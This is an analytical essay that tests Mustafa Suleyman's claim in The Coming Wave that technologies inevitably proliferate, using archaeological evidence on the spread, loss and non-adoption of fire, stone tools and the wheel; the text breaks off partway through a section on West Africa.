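# Fire, Stone Tools and the Wheel in Mustafa Suleyman's Argument That Technologies Always Proliferate

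## What does Suleyman argue from fire, stone tools and the wheel?

*The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman with the writer and publisher Michael Bhaskar, is about what may happen as artificial intelligence and synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms, become cheap and common. Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and later Inflection AI, and the 2025 paperback lists him as chief executive of Microsoft AI. Suleyman and Bhaskar base their forecast on the claim that powerful technologies have spread ever since people first used fire and stone tools, and that the makers of these technologies soon lose control of them.

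The argument depends on four terms. A general-purpose technology is one with many uses that makes many further inventions possible, such as writing or electricity. Suleyman uses "proliferation" to mean that a technology becomes cheaper, easier to use and widespread. A wave is the global spread of a generation of technology built on a new general-purpose technology, as when the combustion engine led to cars, motorways and suburbs. Containment is the ability to monitor, limit, control and, if necessary, close down a technology. Besides bans, Suleyman and Bhaskar include a society's ability to "stop a use case, change a research direction", or keep a technology from people who would do harm with it.

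### What the book says about each technology

On the second page of chapter 1, Suleyman and Bhaskar trace a trend back to the discovery of fire and stone tools. They write that almost every foundational technology since then follows a "single, seemingly immutable law": it "gets cheaper and easier to use, and ultimately it proliferates, far and wide." Their examples range from pickaxes and ploughs to phones and planes.

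The sentence, in chapter 1, is hedged with "seemingly" and "almost every". The hedges make the claim easier to defend but less informative about AI, because a law with exceptions is a generalisation, and anyone applying it to a new case has to ask whether that case might be an exception. Suleyman and Bhaskar do not say at this point what the exceptions are or how many they know of. In chapter 2 they drop the hedges and give technology "a clear, inevitable trajectory" of mass diffusion, which holds "from the earliest flint and bone tools to the latest AI models."

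In chapter 2's fuller account of prehistory, Suleyman and Bhaskar date the earliest stone tools to about three million years ago, long before *Homo sapiens*, citing battered hammerstones and crude knives. This is hard to reconcile with chapter 1, where they call fire and stone tools the first technologies of "our species". They place the hand axe in the first wave in history, and write that it made killing and butchering animals more efficient and was useful against rivals. As early humans learned to use such tools with precision, they began to sew, carve, paint and cook.

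Fire is the next wave. *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species, used it for light, warmth and protection from predators, but Suleyman and Bhaskar are most interested in cooking. They argue that cooked food releases its energy faster, so the human gut could shrink and the brain could grow. Our ancestors' heavy jaws had limited the growth of the skull, and chewing and digesting had taken up much of their time. Cooking freed them to hunt, make tools and build social ties around the campfire. On this account, people are partly the product of their own tools, even in their anatomy. Using fire does not show that *Homo erectus* could light one. Suleyman and Bhaskar do not draw the distinction archaeologists make between fire use, which means keeping and using fire that may come from wildfires, and fire making, which means lighting it at will.

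They call stonework and fire "proto-general-purpose technologies", because both were widespread and both led to new inventions, goods and ways of organising people. The "proto" is reasonable caution, but it also means that the two oldest cases are not quite general-purpose technologies, the class that the argument is about.

Suleyman and Bhaskar write much less about the wheel. They cite Joseph Henrich, a Harvard anthropologist who has also studied how groups lose skills, for the observation that the wheel arrived surprisingly late. Once it existed, they continue, it became a component of chariots, wagons, mills, presses and flywheels. They use it to show that the more tools people have, the more new tools they can imagine and build. This is a claim about how inventions combine, and the passage does not discuss how far the wheel spread or who did without it.

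The best-known grouping of these technologies is in the prologue, which lists the discovery of fire, the invention of the wheel and the harnessing of electricity as turning points in human history. An AI wrote that text, as Suleyman and Bhaskar tell the reader at the end of it, so it is poor evidence of what they think about the wheel. Suleyman does make the general claim himself in his summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club, where he describes technologies that began with "a few precarious experiments" and ended up all over the world, and calls this proliferation the default.

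### Why technologies spread, on Suleyman's account

Suleyman and Bhaskar also explain why technologies spread. Demand for a useful new technology draws in competitors, who make it cheaper and better, and the lower price brings in more buyers. In their words, "Proliferation is catalyzed by two forces: demand and the resulting cost decreases". Copying speeds this up, whether people copy an enemy's better plough or a rival's phone. So does recombination, since each new technology can be used to build others. They trace one such chain back from Uber, which needed smartphones, which needed satellite positioning, which needed satellites, which needed rockets, which needed combustion, which needed language and fire. Larger populations in closer contact also tinker more, and their inventions feed still more people.

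Suleyman and Bhaskar's main illustration is the car. Carl Benz patented his Motorwagen in 1886 and had sold only 69 vehicles by 1893. In 1908 Henry Ford brought out the Model T at $850, when most cars cost about $2,000, and kept cutting the price. The share of Americans who owned a car rose from 10 percent in 1915 to 59 percent in 1930. The printing press spread in a similar way. Europe had one press around 1440 and about a thousand fifty years later. They cite an estimate that printing cut the price of a book 340-fold.

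These cases support the mechanism well, but they all come from societies with markets, and the press is the oldest technology for which Suleyman and Bhaskar give prices or numbers of users. In chapter 1 they attribute invention to competing "inventors, academics, entrepreneurs, and leaders", a description that is hard to apply to *Homo erectus*. Demand and copying may well have spread hand axes in the Stone Age, and if the technique became easier to learn, that may have had an effect similar to falling costs. The evidence for this would have to come from archaeology rather than from Ford's price list.

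Suleyman and Bhaskar also concede that for most of history people rarely experienced the spread of new technology, and most died with the same tools they had been born to. Proliferation looks like the default, they write, only when we "zoom out". But from far enough away, a technique that took five thousand years to cross a continent looks much like one that took fifty, and that difference could matter a great deal to anyone who wants to contain a technology.

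### The list of 24

To show how rare and important general-purpose technologies are, Suleyman and Bhaskar cite a study that found just 24 in human history. The count comes from *Economic Transformations* (2005), by the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar. Their list appears to begin with the domestication of plants, around 9000 BC, and includes the wheel but not fire or stone tools. Lipsey and his co-authors treat the mastery of fire and sharp-edged tools as earlier innovations on which the 24 depend.

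Suleyman and Bhaskar count seven general-purpose technologies in the ten thousand years up to 1000 BC, which matches the study's list for that period: the domestication of plants, the domestication of animals, the smelting of ore, the wheel, writing, bronze and iron. So the study supports them on the wheel but doesn't address whether fire and stone tools belong to the same class. Readers easily miss this gap. A reviewer for Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education, says Suleyman lists 24 technologies that spread indiscriminately across the globe, and in the next sentence starts the series with the discovery of fire.

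### The argument step by step

Suleyman and Bhaskar do not number their premises. A fair reconstruction would be:

1. Almost every foundational technology since fire and stone tools has become cheaper and easier to use, and has spread widely.
2. Demand, falling cost, copying and recombination caused that spread, and they are still at work.
3. AI and synthetic biology are foundational technologies of this kind, and states, companies and researchers have strong incentives to develop them.
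4. So AI and synthetic biology will probably spread widely.
5. Once a technology has spread widely, nobody can control it.
6. AI and synthetic biology have features that make them even harder to control than earlier technologies.
7. So AI and synthetic biology will probably resist containment.

Fire, stone tools and the wheel bear on premise 1 and, to some extent, premise 2. They do not by themselves establish anything after step 4. Premise 5 moves from the claim that technologies spread to the claim that they are uncontrollable, and Suleyman and Bhaskar tend to build that move into their definitions. Their glossary defines "the containment problem" as technology's tendency to diffuse widely and to have effects that nobody can predict or control, but a technology could have one of these tendencies without the other.

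Suleyman and Bhaskar include planes in their list of technologies that proliferated. A few pages later they observe that fewer planes crash than before and that cars have become cleaner and safer. Evidently people continued to control some of the harms of these machines after the machines spread, which is at least partial containment by the book's own broad definition.

Suleyman and Bhaskar's examples show that inventors lose control of how others use their inventions. By their account, Thomas Edison meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and helping the blind, and was horrified when most buyers wanted music. Gutenberg hoped to make money from Bibles, and his press helped bring on the Reformation. But containment concerns whether anyone can control a technology, including governments, which have powers that Edison lacked. Supporting premise 5 therefore requires evidence about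 attempts at control, which Suleyman and Bhaskar discuss in chapter 3 through failed bans and the special case of nuclear weapons.

Suleyman and Bhaskar support premise 6 differently, by naming four features of the coming wave: it has very many uses, it develops extremely fast, it lets small groups have outsized effects, and it is increasingly autonomous. They introduce these features to explain why "this isn't business as usual". If they are right, prehistory is a limited guide to AI, since a hand axe could not improve itself or act on its own. This difference favours their conclusion, but it also means that the conclusion rests on the four features at least as much as on three million years of precedent.

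### Is it true by definition that waves spread?

Premise 1 has a separate problem in how its examples were selected. In chapter 2, Suleyman and Bhaskar write that a technology without vast and almost uncontrolled global spread is a curiosity of history rather than a wave. On that definition, all waves spread by definition, and no discovery about the past could count against the claim. Because "almost uncontrolled" is part of the definition, a general-purpose technology that some society had successfully contained would not be a wave either. The definition therefore largely guarantees their later claim that no effort at containment has achieved "the full-scale arresting of a wave".

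They are not consistent about whether spreading is part of what makes something a wave. Earlier in the same chapter, they define a wave as a group of technologies that come together at about the same time, driven by one or more new general-purpose technologies with deep effects on society. That definition does not mention spread, so that such groups spread would be a real finding. The glossary, however, again includes global diffusion in the definition.

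Even without the definition, hindsight favours successes. We think of ploughs, pottery and phones as foundational because they are everywhere. The history of the car in chapter 2 includes Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot's eighteenth-century steam car, which moved at two miles an hour, and later experiments with electricity and hydrogen. The chapter presents these as early steps towards the Model T, but they could equally be counted as inventions that failed to spread in their day, which would add a few more exceptions to the law.

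Suleyman could reasonably reply by dropping the word "wave" and defending the claim in chapter 1, which is about foundational technologies. That claim can be tested if whoever draws up the list picks technologies for what they can do, without looking at whether they spread. A technique might qualify because it has many possible uses, for example, or because other inventions depend on it. Bekar and colleagues argue for something similar in a later article, which proposes defining general-purpose technologies by their technical characteristics and not by their effects on the economy. This is harder than it sounds because Lipsey and Carlaw's criteria for the 24 already include coming to be widely used across the economy, so anyone who starts from their list is partly selecting for spread. Still, wide use within one economy is different from spread between societies, and fire, cutting tools and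 the wheel would presumably qualify on technical grounds alone.

The test also has to record how a technology came to be where it is. It may have spread from one group to another by contact and copying (diffusion), or migrants may have brought it with them. Separate groups may also have invented it independently, which archaeologists call convergence. A technology may be absent because a group no longer knows how to do something it once could (cultural loss), because the group knows of the technique or could develop it but it offers no net benefit in local conditions (non-adoption), or because the group deliberately decided not to develop, use or share it despite its real advantages (restraint). Any of these absences could count against a law of universal spread, but only restraint would be an example of people choosing to contain something useful.

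### Two theses about containment

Suleyman is not a fatalist, although he titles chapter 1 "Containment Is Not Possible". Chapter 13 is called "Containment Must Be Possible", and Suleyman and Bhaskar close the first chapter by saying that containment does not look possible but that, for everyone's sake, it must be. The first thesis is a forecast drawn from history and present incentives, about which Suleyman writes, "There is nothing I want more than to be proven wrong here". The second is a demand, because they expect uncontained technology to end in catastrophe and the most obvious remedy, surveillance of everyone, to end in dystopia. They don't think stopping is safe either, because in their view societies that stagnate technologically tend to collapse. They propose ten steps, from safeguards in code and DNA to international treaties, which would make sense only if the "seemingly immutable"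 law of proliferation allows exceptions.

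## How did fire and stone tools spread, and were they ever lost?

Fire and stone tools are the oldest cases in Suleyman's argument and the hardest to check. Nobody recorded who learned what from whom, so archaeologists have to infer from burnt bone and chipped rock whether a technique spread and whether the people who had it kept it.

### The earliest fires

The best early evidence of fire use comes from Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa. In a layer about a million years old, archaeologists found ash and burnt bone, stone and sediment, far enough inside the cave that a bush fire is an unlikely cause. In *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave*, Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues (2026) report burning in a deeper layer, somewhere between 1.79 and 1.07 million years old. They shone blue light on small bones and viewed them through a filter that makes burnt bone glow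 red, then checked the results with infrared spectroscopy. Both methods showed that all 32 of the white and grey bones tested from that layer were burnt. The bones came from owl pellets that covered the cave floor, so they are evidence of a fire there but not of cooking. They think early humans probably took fire from wildfires and kept it going until it died.

Such sites are rare. Gowlett (2016), in *The discovery of fire by humans*, counts at most five with traces of burning among some hundreds from between two and one million years ago. This is partly because wind removes ash but leaves stone. But archaeologists have found nothing burnt that is older than 400,000 years among more than half a million pieces of flint and bone at the Caune de l'Arago in southern France. If people at Wonderwerk were using fire a million years ago, its use seems to have spread very little over the next several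 hundred thousand years, despite its obvious benefits.

### Did fire use spread by copying?

MacDonald, Scherjon and colleagues (2021) point out in *Middle Pleistocene fire use* that hearths, charred bone and heated stone begin to turn up repeatedly around 400,000 years ago at sites in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, among populations as different as Neanderthals and early *Homo sapiens*. They argue that this was the first clear case of large-scale diffusion in human evolution.

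They argue by elimination. If separate groups had invented regular fire use independently, they say, they would expect a shared cause, most likely a change in climate. But the severe ice age that might have been the cause ended before evidence of fire becomes more common, and the early sites include both cool and warm conditions. Well-wooded periods, when fuel was plentiful, had come and gone many times before. Migration doesn't fit either. Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* had separated well before 400,000 years ago and went on living on different continents, so no single people can have carried fire to all these places. But the two populations did meet, because ancient DNA shows that they interbred. MacDonald and colleagues add that a visitor could learn to handle fire by watching for a few days.

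The case against migration is stronger than the case against independent invention, which depends on climate having been the trigger. Brains, and the energy needed to run them, had also been growing in several populations at once, and this could have been the trigger instead. MacDonald and colleagues also concede that dating for this period is too imprecise to distinguish copying from migration by how fast fire use spread. The change took place within perhaps 50,000 years, or about 2,000 generations, which is quick by geological standards but long enough for almost any process. And if fire use was so easy to learn by watching, it is puzzling that it didn't spread sooner, especially as they think that even our common ancestor with chimpanzees was tolerant enough of strangers to learn this way.

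Fire did not reach everyone either. *Homo floresiensis* was a small human species on the Indonesian island of Flores. *Taphonomic analysis at Liang Bua reveals the behavioral and technological capabilities* covers 3,155 bones of *Stegodon*, an extinct relative of the elephant, from the cave where *H. floresiensis* lived. Only one bone was burnt, probably by *Homo sapiens* long afterwards.

### Fire making at Barnham

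Evidence of making fire is much scarcer than this evidence of using it. Until recently, the oldest was wear on handaxes from French Neanderthal sites of about 50,000 years ago, apparently from striking pyrite, a mineral that gives off sparks when it hits flint. In December 2025, Rob Davis, Nick Ashton and colleagues reported older evidence in *Nature*, from a disused clay pit at Barnham in eastern England. The heated soil there is about 415,000 years old, according to Nature Asia's *Early evidence for deliberate fire-making* (2025).

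The team found a patch of reddened clay, four heat-shattered handaxes and two small pieces of pyrite. They heated unburnt samples from the site to compare with the reddened clay. Why Evolution Is True's *Earliest evidence for humans making fire* (2025), which quotes the paper at length, says the closest match came from twelve or more four-hour burns at 400 or 600°C. Repeated burning on one spot looks more like a hearth than a wildfire. The nearest accessible pyrite was about 15 kilometres away, so somebody had probably carried the pieces in.

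The hearth counts as evidence of fire making only because of the pyrite, which has no marks of use. In the peer-review file for *Earliest evidence of fire-making*, the archaeologist Ségolène Vandevelde recommended publication but asked the team to replace "indicates" with "strongly suggests". The palaeoanthropologist John Hawks, in *Sparking ancient fires*, notes that one of the two pieces was a surface find, and that pyrite near a fire does not prove that anyone lit that fire with it. These cautions are fair, but it is hard to explain why the pyrite was so far from its source if no one used it to make fire.

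Archaeologists who accept the find disagree about how far the skill had spread. Ashton told The New York Times (2025) that anyone who met people with this skill would have wanted to copy them, which is close to Suleyman's account of how technologies spread. The anthropologist Michael Chazan told the same paper that the experiment looked local, since many Neanderthals had no suitable stone. Dennis Sandgathe, an archaeologist at Simon Fraser University in Canada, thinks people discovered and forgot fire making many times. In Scientific American's *Ancient humans were making fire 350,000 years earlier than scientists realized*, he points out that dozens of other sites of this period have produced no pyrite.

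That absence is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the Barnham pieces had turned to iron oxide and excavators could easily miss smaller ones. People may also have used another method. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Evidence found that humans made fire 400,000 years ago* (2025), the archaeologist Andreu Ollé suggests that rubbing plant materials together is easier than striking sparks, and a wooden fire drill would almost never survive. The Barnham finds show that one group could probably light fires, but it is still unknown whether its neighbours could.

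### Did Neanderthals lose fire?

Long before the Barnham findings, Sandgathe had argued that people could lose the use of fire. At two caves in south-west France, Pech de l'Azé IV and Roc de Marsal, Sandgathe and colleagues found plenty of burning in layers from temperate periods and very little in layers from cold ones, when people would seem to have needed fire most. They later found the same pattern at sites in Spain, Germany and the Czech Republic. They argue that these Neanderthals could not light fires and depended on wildfires. Lightning starts fewer wildfires in a cold, dry climate, so the groups would have gone without fire and eventually forgotten how to use it.

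The archaeologist Andrew Sorensen objected that lightning fires would have become only somewhat rarer, so Neanderthals would still have come across them. He suggested that wood was scarce in cold periods and people made small, brief fires that left little trace. Sandgathe and colleagues replied that some of the caves contain so many stone tools that even small fires would have burnt a few. Another archaeologist, Amanda Henry, proposed that gathering fuel had come to take more energy than cooking saved. In that case, Neanderthals would have chosen not to use fire rather than lost the ability to use it.

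*Use it or lose it* (Arinyo i Prats, Sandgathe and colleagues, 2025) tests Sorensen's objection with a model called EMBERS. Sandgathe therefore co-wrote a test of his own hypothesis. The model describes an isolated group that cannot light fires but knows how to find a wildfire, carry an ember home and build a campfire from it. Between wildfires, the number of people with these skills shrinks exponentially. Each new wildfire restores that number to its maximum, but if it falls below one, the group loses the skills for good. The simulation covers 1,000 years.

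The core of the model is a short formula. If a group starts with N experts and their number decays at rate r while the skill goes unused, then N × e^(−rt) of them are left after t years. That number reaches one when

t = ln(N) / r.

As an illustration, if the number of experts halved every five years, eight experts would dwindle to one in 15 years, so the skill would last 15 years. With sixteen experts it would last only 20, because doubling the number adds just one more halving. If people forgot half as fast, the skill would last 30 years with the original eight. This is why Arinyo i Prats and colleagues find that the rate of forgetting matters more than the number of experts.

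Irregular gaps between wildfires matter even more. If wildfires come every four years on average, a thousand years contain about 250 gaps, and the group has to survive every one. Suppose again, for illustration, that each gap has a 1 percent chance of lasting too long. The chance of getting through all 250 is then 0.99^250, or about 8 percent. In one set of runs with the same average gap, about 14 experts were enough when the gaps were moderately irregular. When the irregularity doubled, all 60 members of the group had to be experts, including the babies.

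With up to 43 experts and moderately slow forgetting, the group can keep its knowledge of fire for 15 years without a wildfire. Even when the average gap between wildfires was shorter than that, about two-thirds of the combinations of model settings ended in loss. Arinyo i Prats and colleagues conclude that loss was more likely than retention, but the count alone doesn't support this, because two-thirds would be a probability only if every setting in their ranges were equally realistic.

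Some of the model's assumptions favour retention. Studies of skills such as resuscitation found forgetting times of two months to four years, and the model allows up to sixteen years. Other assumptions favour loss. The group has no neighbours to borrow an ember from, and its campfires last only days or weeks. If Neanderthals could keep a fire alive for a year, or fetch one from the next valley, the gaps without fire that put the skill at risk would largely disappear. EMBERS therefore answers Sorensen's narrow point by showing that a group could forget how to use wildfire while still meeting one occasionally, but it does not show that any Neanderthals did.

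Barnham makes it hard to maintain that nobody could make fire before 50,000 years ago. A group with flint and pyrite can practise whenever it likes, however long the gaps between wildfires. But Barnham dates from a warm period, hundreds of thousands of years before the cold layers in the French caves, so it doesn't show what the Neanderthals there knew. If Sandgathe is right about them, more was forgotten than we thought, because somebody in Europe had known how to light a fire and later groups did not.

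### People who could not light a fire

Recent history makes this more plausible. McCauley and colleagues, whose survey Arinyo i Prats and colleagues summarise, reviewed written accounts of 93 hunter-gatherer groups and found five that could not make fire when the accounts were written. They counted only groups explicitly described as unable to do so. The Onge of the Andaman Islands and the Yuquí of Bolivia collected natural fire, kept it alive as long as they could, and borrowed a burning stick from a neighbour if it went out. The Sirionó, also of Bolivia, said they had once known how to make fire by friction. If all their fires died, they raided other settlements for a new one. The northern Aché of Paraguay remembered only parts of the method, while the southern Aché could still make fire. The Warlpiri of Australia relied on factory-made matches.

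The last case differs from the others because people who can count on matches have little reason to keep a harder method. All five groups still had fire, but some of them had lost the ability to start it and relied on neighbours instead. Fire use can therefore be nearly universal while fire making is patchy, and a claim that "fire" spread everywhere hides the difference. Hawks makes a related point about the distant past, that people who live by fire mostly carry embers from camp to camp and light a new fire only as a backup.

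### Were early stone tools copied at all?

Stone tools survive far better than fire, so their dates are firmer. The oldest known, from Lomekwi 3 in Kenya, are 3.3 million years old, according to Gowlett. Handaxes, which are shaped on both faces, appear in Africa about 1.75 million years ago. MacDonald and colleagues date their arrival in Europe to 600,000 to 700,000 years ago, around a million years later. They think migrants brought the tools, which would not count as diffusion.

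Some researchers doubt that the earliest toolmakers copied each other's methods. *Early Stone Tools and Cultural Transmission* (2017), by Claudio Tennie and colleagues, argues that the default assumption should be that they did not. An individual who needed a sharp edge and had stones to hand might have worked out alone how to strike a flake, and the next individual might have done the same. William Snyder, Jonathan Reeves and Tennie later gave 25 people with no knapping experience a task that required a cutting tool, and found that they reinvented the early techniques without seeing anyone use them. However, these were modern adults who had grown up with knives. Thomas Morgan and colleagues had found in a 2015 experiment that people make better flakes when someone teaches them, especially in words, but this doesn't settle Tennie's question of whether early toolmakers needed teaching.

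Handaxes kept roughly the same form for more than a million years across very different environments. In *The Acheulean Handaxe* (2016), Raymond Corbey and colleagues suggested that the tendency to make them was partly genetic, as with the song of some birds. Critics answered that handaxes vary considerably, particularly the later ones, which is hard to reconcile with an inherited template.

The Levallois technique, which appears around 300,000 years ago, is a much better case for copying. The knapper first shapes a block of stone so that one further blow will release a large, thin flake of the intended form. According to MacDonald and colleagues, modern experiments suggest that people can probably learn this only through long, close observation and active teaching. The technique appears across Africa, western Asia and Europe within a fairly narrow span of time, among both Neanderthals and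 *Homo sapiens*. But Daniel Adler and colleagues argued in 2014, based on finds from Nor Geghi 1 in Armenia, that local knappers had developed Levallois out of their own handaxe-making, which would make it an independent invention there.

The dispute matters because Suleyman's mechanism depends on copying. If every maker of flakes worked out the technique independently, flakes would still be found wherever there were hands, stones and carcasses, and their distribution would look like proliferation even though no one had copied anyone else. Reinvention would also make a technology hard to contain, since cutting off contact cannot stop people from thinking of the same thing. But it is a different process from copying, and it may account for most of Suleyman's nearly three million years of precedent.

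### Tasmania and the Polar Inuit

Joseph Henrich's theory of how groups lose skills starts with Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and when Europeans arrived, its few thousand people had one of the simplest toolkits on record. They no longer made bone tools or caught scaled fish, as their ancestors had. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Henrich attributed these losses to the island's small population.

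In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies turn out worse than the original, but a few turn out better, and a larger group produces more of these lucky improvements. The average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N),

where N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short, and β is how much copies vary. Skill declines if N is too small. When α is seven times β, to take an illustrative figure, the group needs about 620 learners to hold its ground. When α is eight times β, it needs about 1,670. On this account a shrinking or newly isolated population loses its most difficult techniques and keeps the easy ones.

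Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) that the theory's model links population to skill only under implausible conditions, such as learners reliably picking out and copying the best practitioner, and that its predictions conflict with the archaeological and ethnographic evidence. The Tasmanians may instead have given up fishing because fattier foods were a better choice than fish in a cooling climate, as the archaeologist Harry Allen proposed in 1979. In EMBERS, the number of experts had less effect than anything else that Arinyo i Prats and colleagues varied, which also counts against putting too much weight on population.

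The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a clearer example of loss, because they could explain what had happened. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their elders, who knew the most. European explorers who visited in mid-century found that the survivors remembered kayaks, bows and arrows, fish spears and the heat-saving entrances of snow houses, but could no longer make them. All of these were useful in the Arctic, and nobody had decided to do without them. In the 1860s Inuit from Baffin Island reached the area, and the Polar Inuit learned to make kayaks and bows again.

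## Where did the wheel spread, and where did people do without it?

The wheel is far younger than fire or stone tools, so archaeologists can trace its early history more closely. It reached much of Europe and the Near East within a few centuries. But people in several other places did without it for very long periods, and in one region they gave it up after using it for thousands of years.

### A fast start

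Radiocarbon dating overturned the archaeologist V. Gordon Childe's timetable for the spread of wheeled vehicles. In the early 1950s he thought that they began in Mesopotamia around 3000 BC and spread slowly, reaching northern Europe around 1000 BC and Britain around 500 BC. *The earliest evidence of wheeled vehicles in Europe and the Near East* (Bakker, Kruk and colleagues, 1999) compared finds from both regions, including clay tablets from Uruk in Mesopotamia with pictures of carts, a pot from Bronocice in southern Poland with a drawing of a four-wheeled vehicle, and 20 metres of wheel ruts at a megalithic tomb at Flintbek in northern Germany. Bondár, in *Prehistoric Innovations*, reports that all three date to between about 3500 and 3350 BC, although Uruk and Flintbek are more than 3,500 kilometres apart.

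The dates are less exact than they sound. The Bronocice date comes from a cattle bone, which *The Neolithic burial sequence at Flintbek LA 3, north Germany* (Mischka 2011) lists as 3631 to 3380 BC. The oldest surviving wheel from a vehicle, found in the Ljubljana Marshes in Slovenia, is between 5,100 and 5,350 years old. Even so, the wheel's spread is probably the best prehistoric case for Suleyman's claim that useful technologies spread quickly. It is weaker support for his claim about falling prices, since Bondár thinks the first vehicles belonged to a privileged few and showed their owners' rank.

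Nobody knows whether the wheel spread from one place. Bakker and colleagues concluded that it came to Europe from Mesopotamia. But Albert Lanting, who wrote most of their paper, later wrote to Bakker that the European evidence was clearly older, and that on the known data "'Europe' obviously wins". Bondár argues that the wheel was invented independently in several places. Klimscha and Neumann suggest the land north of the Black Sea as the origin, because it has the earliest sequence of sledges and wheeled vehicles. The archaeologist David Anthony, in AramcoWorld's *Why Reinvent the Wheel?*, doubts that anyone can choose between the candidates yet. Dates alone can't settle the question, because rapid copying and parallel invention would both produce finds of about the same age.

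### Copper mines and the first axle

Richard Bulliet, a historian at Columbia University, thinks copper miners in the Carpathian Mountains invented the wheel, perhaps as early as 3900 BC. The main evidence is more than 150 clay models of four-wheeled wagons, apparently drinking mugs, made by people of the Boleráz culture from about 3600 BC. The wheels are fixed to their axles, there is no sign of a yoke, and some of the sides have a basket pattern. Bulliet thinks they represent ore baskets that miners pushed by hand.

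Alacoque, Bulliet and James (2024), in *Reconstructing the invention of the wheel using computational structural analysis and design*, propose how the miners got there. They would have started with loose rollers, which work only if someone keeps carrying the spent ones round to the front. Sockets under the basket would have held the rollers in place, at the price of some rubbing. Cutting away the middle of each roller then left a thin axle between two discs. This made the basket much easier to push, because the friction acts close to the centre of the axle while the ground turns the wheel at its rim. Roughly,

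push = μ × load × (axle radius / wheel radius),

where μ is the coefficient of friction between the axle and its socket. Suppose μ is 0.3 and the load weighs 100 kilograms. Dragging it on runners with the same friction takes as much force as holding up 30 kilograms. With an axle one-tenth as thick as the wheel, it takes as much as holding up three.

Alacoque and colleagues started an algorithm with a solid roller and had it reduce the pushing force while keeping the structure stiff. After 776 rounds of small changes, it produced two wheels on an axle. This shows that small improvements could lead from roller to wheel, but they had looked for a starting point and a goal that would produce that result, so the result is weak evidence that miners took this route. They acknowledge that there is no direct evidence of rollers in the Carpathians, and they cite no actual mine cart.

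The modelling is more useful for showing why a wheel is hard to get right. A thin axle turns easily but bends or breaks. Wheels fixed to an axle drag when the cart turns a corner. This matters little in a straight tunnel but a lot in a field. Bulliet dates wheels that turn independently to about 500 years later. A heavy wagon also needs an animal to pull it, usually an ox, which someone has to train and feed for years. Bondár notes that communities with wheeled vehicles left bones from cattle that had died at an older age, whereas earlier farmers in southern Europe had killed most of their sheep, goats and pigs young.

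Wheels also need suitable ground. James, one of the engineers, told Georgia Tech (2024) that rollers need flat, firm, level terrain and a straight path. Wheels are less demanding, but still unsuited to a steep forest track. All this makes the wheel's late arrival, which Suleyman and Bhaskar remark on, less surprising. It also means that people could know what a wheel was and have no good use for one.

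### Why the Middle East gave up carts

The Middle East had chariots, wagons and ox carts for thousands of years before nearly all of them disappeared. According to Columbia News' *Professor’s Freewheeling Investigation of Wheels*, Bulliet dates their disappearance to between about AD 200 and 500, and the return of wheeled vehicles in most areas to after 1800. A French traveller in the 1780s saw no carts anywhere in Syria. Potter's wheels and waterwheels stayed in use throughout.

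Bulliet (1973), in *Why They Lost The Wheel*, argued that carts disappeared because the pack camel was cheaper. A camel carried 300 to 500 pounds (about 140 to 230 kilograms), ate desert plants that cost nothing, and needed far less wood than a wagon in a region with few trees. Under the price edict of the Roman emperor Diocletian, from around AD 300, camel transport was about 20 percent cheaper than wagon transport. Bulliet rejected the usual explanation, that the Roman roads had decayed. He replied that the roads decayed because the carts had gone, and that a dry climate suits carts well even without roads.

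People had domesticated camels thousands of years earlier, so Bulliet also had to explain the delay. Camel breeders first needed a better saddle, which let them fight effectively from camelback and take control of the caravan trade. They settled near farms and towns in large numbers only after that. Farmers then began renting camels instead of keeping wagons, and wagon makers lost their customers.

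In an interview with Castro and Yazdani (2023) in *Camel Caravans as a Mode of Production in Postclassical Afro-Eurasia*, Bulliet estimated that moving a ton of goods from Baghdad to Nishapur in Iran, a journey of about 1,600 kilometres and 50 days, would take 33 porters, 16 donkeys with four drivers, or six camels with one man. The porters and donkeys would also need food on the way, while the camels could largely feed themselves.

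Castro and Yazdani call Bulliet's 1975 book, *The Camel and the Wheel*, "controversial". One weakness is that the Baghdad example leaves out ox carts, so the comparison between camels and ox carts depends heavily on Diocletian's edict, which set maximum prices and did not record what people paid. A 20 percent saving would persuade a merchant to switch, but it is less clear why a farmer with an ox would stop carting hay home. Better evidence comes from the places where carts stayed in use, which were northern Turkey and Iran's Caspian coast, where camels did badly or Islam arrived late, and Central Asia, where wagon harness was more efficient. This is roughly the pattern to expect if camels replaced carts because they were cheaper.

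This was at first an unusual case of non-adoption, since people who knew the wheel well stopped using it because it was no longer economical. It later became cultural loss, as Bulliet writes that knowledge of wheeled vehicles had long since disappeared from the region when Turks brought some wagons back in the 11th century. The choice also had drawbacks that no merchant in AD 300 could have foreseen. Bulliet told Castro and Yazdani that villagers without carts or wheelbarrows could buy only what they could carry home, and that the region missed the improvements that European carriage makers began in the 16th century.

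### Wheels on figurines in Mesoamerica

People in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay animals. Diehl and Mandeville (1987), in *Tula, and wheeled animal effigies in Mesoamerica*, found that wheels were common in the Americas before Columbus only on such effigies. Archaeologists once took them for toys, but the Bowers Museum points out that people in Veracruz placed groups of them in mounds, an unlikely place for a child's toy. Alacoque and colleagues accept the effigies as an independent invention of the wheel, though as far as anyone knows, nobody made a cart.

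Cabinet gives the two usual explanations for the absence of carts in Mesoamerica, a lack of draught animals and rugged country. The lack of animals cannot be the whole answer if Bulliet is right that miners in the Carpathians pushed their carts themselves. In China, too, wheelbarrows carried much of the traffic. Rugged country explains the absence better in some places than in others, since Mesoamerica has plains as well as mountains. Still, a society with neither oxen nor a network of level tracks would have gained much less from carts than Mesopotamia did. This looks like non-adoption, although no Mesoamerican account survives to confirm it. By the time the Spanish arrived, people had stopped making even the wheeled figurines.

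### Would wheels have paid in West Africa?

West Africans knew about wheels. Law (1980), in *Wheeled transport in pre-colonial West Africa*, describes carriages brought from Europe from the 17th century onwards and a few built by local craftsmen. Rulers used them for ceremonies and occasionally in war. People carried goods on their heads or, less often, on pack animals.

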